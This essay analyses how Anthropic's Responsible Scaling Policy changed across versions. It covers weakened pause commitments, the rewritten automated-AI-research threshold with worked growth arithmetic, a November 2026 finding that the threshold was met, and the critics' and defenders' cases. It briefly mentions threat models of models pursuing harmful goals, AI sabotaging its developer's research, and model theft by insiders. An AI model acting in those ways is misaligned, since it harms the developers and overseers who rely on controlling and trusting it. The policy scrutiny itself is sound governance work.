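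Eight of these changes loosen or remove a provision, six add or tighten one, and two have no clear direction. The count is not very informative, because the loss of an unconditional safety promise counts the same as sending Risk Reports to fewer recipients.

### What the dates show

Besides the late tests and the replaced tasks, Anthropic found two other shortfalls when it reviewed its first year under the policy. In some tests, it had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting the model reason step by step. It had also failed to design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, according to Anthropic's website log. Version 2.0 relaxed or clarified the rules behind three of the four shortfalls. The company responded to the other, the missing techniques, mainly by changing its practice and starting to track the gaps.

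The case for changing the safety margin is good, because Anthropic said its methods couldn't produce the confident predictions the margin required, and a rule that can't be followed provides no protection. The case for lengthening the interval is weaker, because missing a deadline by three days is poor evidence that the deadline should be three months later.

The next two versions changed duties that were about to apply. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The original promise would have required tests for the next level by about then, but Anthropic had dropped it 52 days earlier. The replacement, a promise to reconsider thresholds after upgrading safeguards, applies later in the process and can result in no new tests. Version 2.1 added some of the missing detail on higher thresholds, so Anthropic hadn't abandoned the preparation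 altogether. But its website describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and lists the new promise without mentioning the one it replaced. Readers have to open the policy's own changelog to learn about the replacement.

Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before Anthropic activated it. The old standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that people were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft.

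That argument compares two dangers without giving a probability for either. An insider who stole a model and posted it online would also give many people an unguarded copy. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak but couldn't recall the copy. The company may still be right that few employees could do this, but its argument would have been easier to believe if Anthropic had published it months before the company needed to meet the standard.

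### Commitments that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 replaced the unconditional promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with a table that lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another.

For AI that helps novices make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's own plan is close to its recommendation for the industry. It promises protections at least as strong as those it activated in 2025 and expects to meet the industry recommendation too. The two are much further apart for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The developer should also account for malicious insiders, including its chief executive. Anthropic's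 own plan is a list of projects, and the policy states that the company can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI alone.

An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a duty. It calls models "highly capable" if they cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
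| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

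The first two commitments are demanding when they apply, because the delays have no maximum length. But suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival has strong safeguards while the other has almost none. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead. The second doesn't apply either, because it requires strong arguments from every competitor. So one careless company is enough to remove any duty to delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision open.

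Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to judge. If neither company knows what its rivals are doing, Anthropic's appendix requires no delay, whereas OpenAI must still keep its usual safeguards under its rival-release clause.

### One threshold through five versions

The threshold for automated AI research decides when the strictest parts of the policy apply, and Anthropic has rewritten it repeatedly.

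| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate levels: full automation of entry-level research, and a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling | To set out which safeguards each level needs |
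| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Part of the general rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, measured by what AI can do and not by how productive researchers are | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to even greater acceleration | A doubling relative to a world without AI help could otherwise count even if progress was steady or slowing |

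Some arithmetic shows how much the April clarification matters. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and better algorithms make that power go three times as far, for a ninefold gain overall. Gains multiply from year to year, so two years of progress in one means a gain of

$$9^2 = 81.$$

Now suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, that this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and that computing power still only triples. Algorithms improve by $3^2 = 9$ times in the year, and the overall gain is $3 \times 9 = 27$. Progress is then

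$$\frac{\ln 27}{\ln 9} = 1.5$$

times as fast as normal. The company would have crossed the threshold on one reading of version 3.0 and be well short of it under version 3.1. To reach 81 without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in one.

The July version specified the baselines for a doubling. Progress must be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and at least twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose that fastest rate was 15 points a year on some index, but models would now improve by only 8 without AI because other sources of progress are diminishing. If AI raises the rate to 16, it has doubled the expected rate, but the threshold isn't met because that would take at least 30.

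Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing speed. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the pace may stay the same for years. This reasoning is coherent, but a company could lose the ability to understand its own research while progress stayed steady, if AI did most of the research. Neither part of the threshold would detect that unless the AI could replace the entire research staff. Anthropic has a separate row for AI that could sabotage its work, which covers some of this danger.

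The change from version 2.1 to version 3.4 is larger than either clarification. In 2025, one of the two levels was the ability to fully automate the work of an *entry-level* researcher. The corresponding test is now whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Crossing the lower level used to require Anthropic to explain the most relevant risks from models pursuing harmful goals and how it had dealt with them. Risk Reports now cover such risks for all the models in their scope. But a reader who followed only the amendments since February 2026 wouldn't know that the policy had once contained the lower level.

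### Which part Anthropic activated in November 2026

Just before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This was the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic had declared met, based on expected progress, in its securities filing of 10 November.

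Zinner traces how the language had hardened over two weeks. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so at first the finding was available only in a document for investors.

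Earlier measurements had come close to the threshold. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR's November study, which found a similar speed-up, by promising a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

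The policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to have in place at this threshold, and the company had already finished some of them, so "activated" may wrongly suggest that it switched on a new set of safeguards. One measure is to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. Anthropic reported that its automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, taking one or two days where people took weeks or months. The comparisons covered only the filters for biological weapons, though the goal also included chemical weapons.

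Other measures include security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of how models behave. On security, Anthropic said it had built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular model, and had rolled out signing for all its internal model traffic. On 19 October, three weeks before declaring the threshold met, it retired the time-bound goal for its behavioural checks, though it continues the checks.

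It is less clear whether the finding triggered the policy's strictest duties. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. But Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold without any highly capable model. In the table of plans, Anthropic does promise Risk Reports with outside review at this level, but a footnote says the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

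The same difficulty affects the commitments that depend on competitors. The first covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply to a forecast. But with OpenAI so close behind or ahead, Anthropic probably doesn't have clear evidence that it is alone. The board could remove much of the uncertainty by adding a sentence on whether a finding about expected progress counts as a finding about a model.

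On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced several restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as first steps towards five principles he wants legislators to adopt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic would have to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones. Amodei's essay recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, delayed the full internal use of another model, and paused general releases of new frontier models.

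Anthropic used the delay to strengthen its security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and neither news report connects these measures with the research threshold. We therefore cannot credit the policy with causing them, though they came less than three weeks after the finding and address the same danger.

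None of these restrictions appears in version 3.4. Amodei wrote that the company hopes "to formalize" the steps over time. Until it does, Anthropic could shorten the wait from 14 days to none without amending its policy. OpenAI's blog posts after the Hugging Face attack left outsiders with the same uncertainty.

### The case for version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument for giving up its unconditional promise is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company also loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

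Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It explained why this had failed when it announced version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were also ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available. The company took precautions in these cases, but its uncertainty about the risk gave governments little reason to act, and politicians had become more interested in competition and growth.

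One company might also be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from the most capable state attackers. RAND considered such protection "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily. It said this would have undermined the policy's intent, and chose to restructure openly before its models reached those levels.

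Holden Karnofsky also defended the rewrite in February 2026, pointing to the pressure that strict commitments put on staff to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic's complaint about rigid lists of controls supports the change. A required control may be useless against the real danger, while a company that has to argue that its models are safe can choose a better one.

These are serious reasons, and parts of the old policy had worked. Anthropic says it built better filters against questions about weapons because of the promise, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

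### The case against it

Critics say that Anthropic removed its central promise just as the promise was becoming hard to keep. The AI policy newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He described the new policy as a plan of action with no real commitments. Since Anthropic can change the plan at any time, he thinks outsiders have to trust the company's judgement.

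Anthropic says that its industry-wide recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk low. Mowshowitz also points out that if Anthropic does less than it recommends, its measures are probably insufficient by its own account. He cites the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who says that failing to match those recommendations while Anthropic is ahead would show that its experiment in governing itself had largely failed.

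The Future of Life Institute objects to Anthropic's conduct more broadly. On 18 November it published a statement condemning the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself. Techkoll reports that the signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman and a co-founder of xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage. The claim about investors is Tegmark's own account. The statement doesn't settle whether the February amendment was justified, but it helps explain why critics don't trust a policy that relies on the company's discretion.

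### Weighing the two readings

The record partly supports the critics on timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. But the original promise had already become binding once, in May 2025, and Anthropic had activated the safeguards it required. In February Anthropic also published a report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, even though it considered the threshold uncrossed. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic kept the promise when it first applied, but withdrew it before a much harder test.

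Both sides seem to accept that the old promise might soon have forced a long pause, but they disagree about whether that pause would have made the world safer. Anthropic's argument works if rivals are close behind, are less careful, and wouldn't respond to the pause by slowing down or accepting regulation. The company gives no estimate for any of these in its announcement.

The last condition fits badly with another of Anthropic's beliefs. Amodei argues that responsible companies can start a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become interested in the same practice after a few such conversations. If rivals copy what Anthropic does, a credible promise to pause might have influenced them too. The likely reply is that practices that demand little of a company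 spread more easily than demanding ones, and a long pause could make a company lose its position. If so, the Race to the Top is least effective for the safeguards that matter most. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes the related objection that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so getting others to copy them isn't worth the extra speed that the race brings.

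The delay announced in November is evidence for both sides. It shows that Anthropic will slow down without a rule forcing it to, and that it doesn't consider every unilateral delay dangerous. Mathur reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay before it was announced, so regulators and rivals couldn't plan around it.

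Anthropic could have made a narrower change by keeping the duty to pause as the default and allowing an exception when the board and the Trust both found, on published evidence, that a less careful rival was about to build an equally dangerous model. This would have addressed the argument about competitors while requiring the company to prove that the exception applied. Part of the approval process already exists, because both bodies must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. The exception would also have let Anthropic proceed when no company could implement a safeguard alone, provided that a rival was close. When no rival is close, Anthropic's own appendix recommends waiting.

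### Version 1.0 beside version 3.4

The ledger records individual changes, so the last task is to compare version 1.0 with the current version. The descriptions of version 1.0's duties come from GovAI and Anthropic's changelog.

| Commitment | Version 1.0 | Version 3.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing without adequate safeguards | Required before models reach the next safety level | Required only in two situations that depend on competitors | Weaker |
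| Protection against novice weapon-makers | Detailed controls for models at ASL-3 | Existing protections, which Anthropic promises to maintain or improve | Survives |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Every three months, with some methods specified | Evidence on each covered model in a report every three to six months, with methods left open | Disputed |
| Defining tests for the next level in advance | Required | Not required | Gone |
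| Regular public reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months | Stronger |
| Review by outsiders | Not required | Required for some reports, and whenever the Trust asks | Stronger |
| A named officer in charge | Required | Required, with regular briefings for the Trust and several ways for staff to report breaches | Stronger |

Anthropic now promises to tell people more but promises less about what it will do when safeguards fall short. Better information is valuable. METR needed access to the private version of the August report to find that the public version understated the acceleration. But a Risk Report can accurately describe an unacceptable danger without obliging anyone to stop.

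Two careful coders could still disagree about several rows. One might code the duty to pause as removed because its conditions may never be met. Another might code it as only weakened, because if the conditions were met, the delays would have no time limit. The change from required tests to written arguments is even harder to code. An argument has to cover dangers that a fixed test would miss, and Anthropic must now show that a model is safe, whereas a low test score used to be enough. But outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument, and Anthropic's own executives decide whether the argument is strong enough.

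All three versions of the policy would have required roughly the same protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but they differ on the November 2026 finding that progress was about to double. Version 1.0 had no threshold for AI research, so the finding alone would not have triggered anything, although models would probably have passed its threshold for self-copying long before. Version 2.2 would have barred Anthropic from training or deploying a model that posed this danger without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under version 3.4, Anthropic declared the threshold met and said it was evaluating the implications. An auditor who compared later versions only with version 1.0 would therefore miss that version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, was the strictest on this danger.
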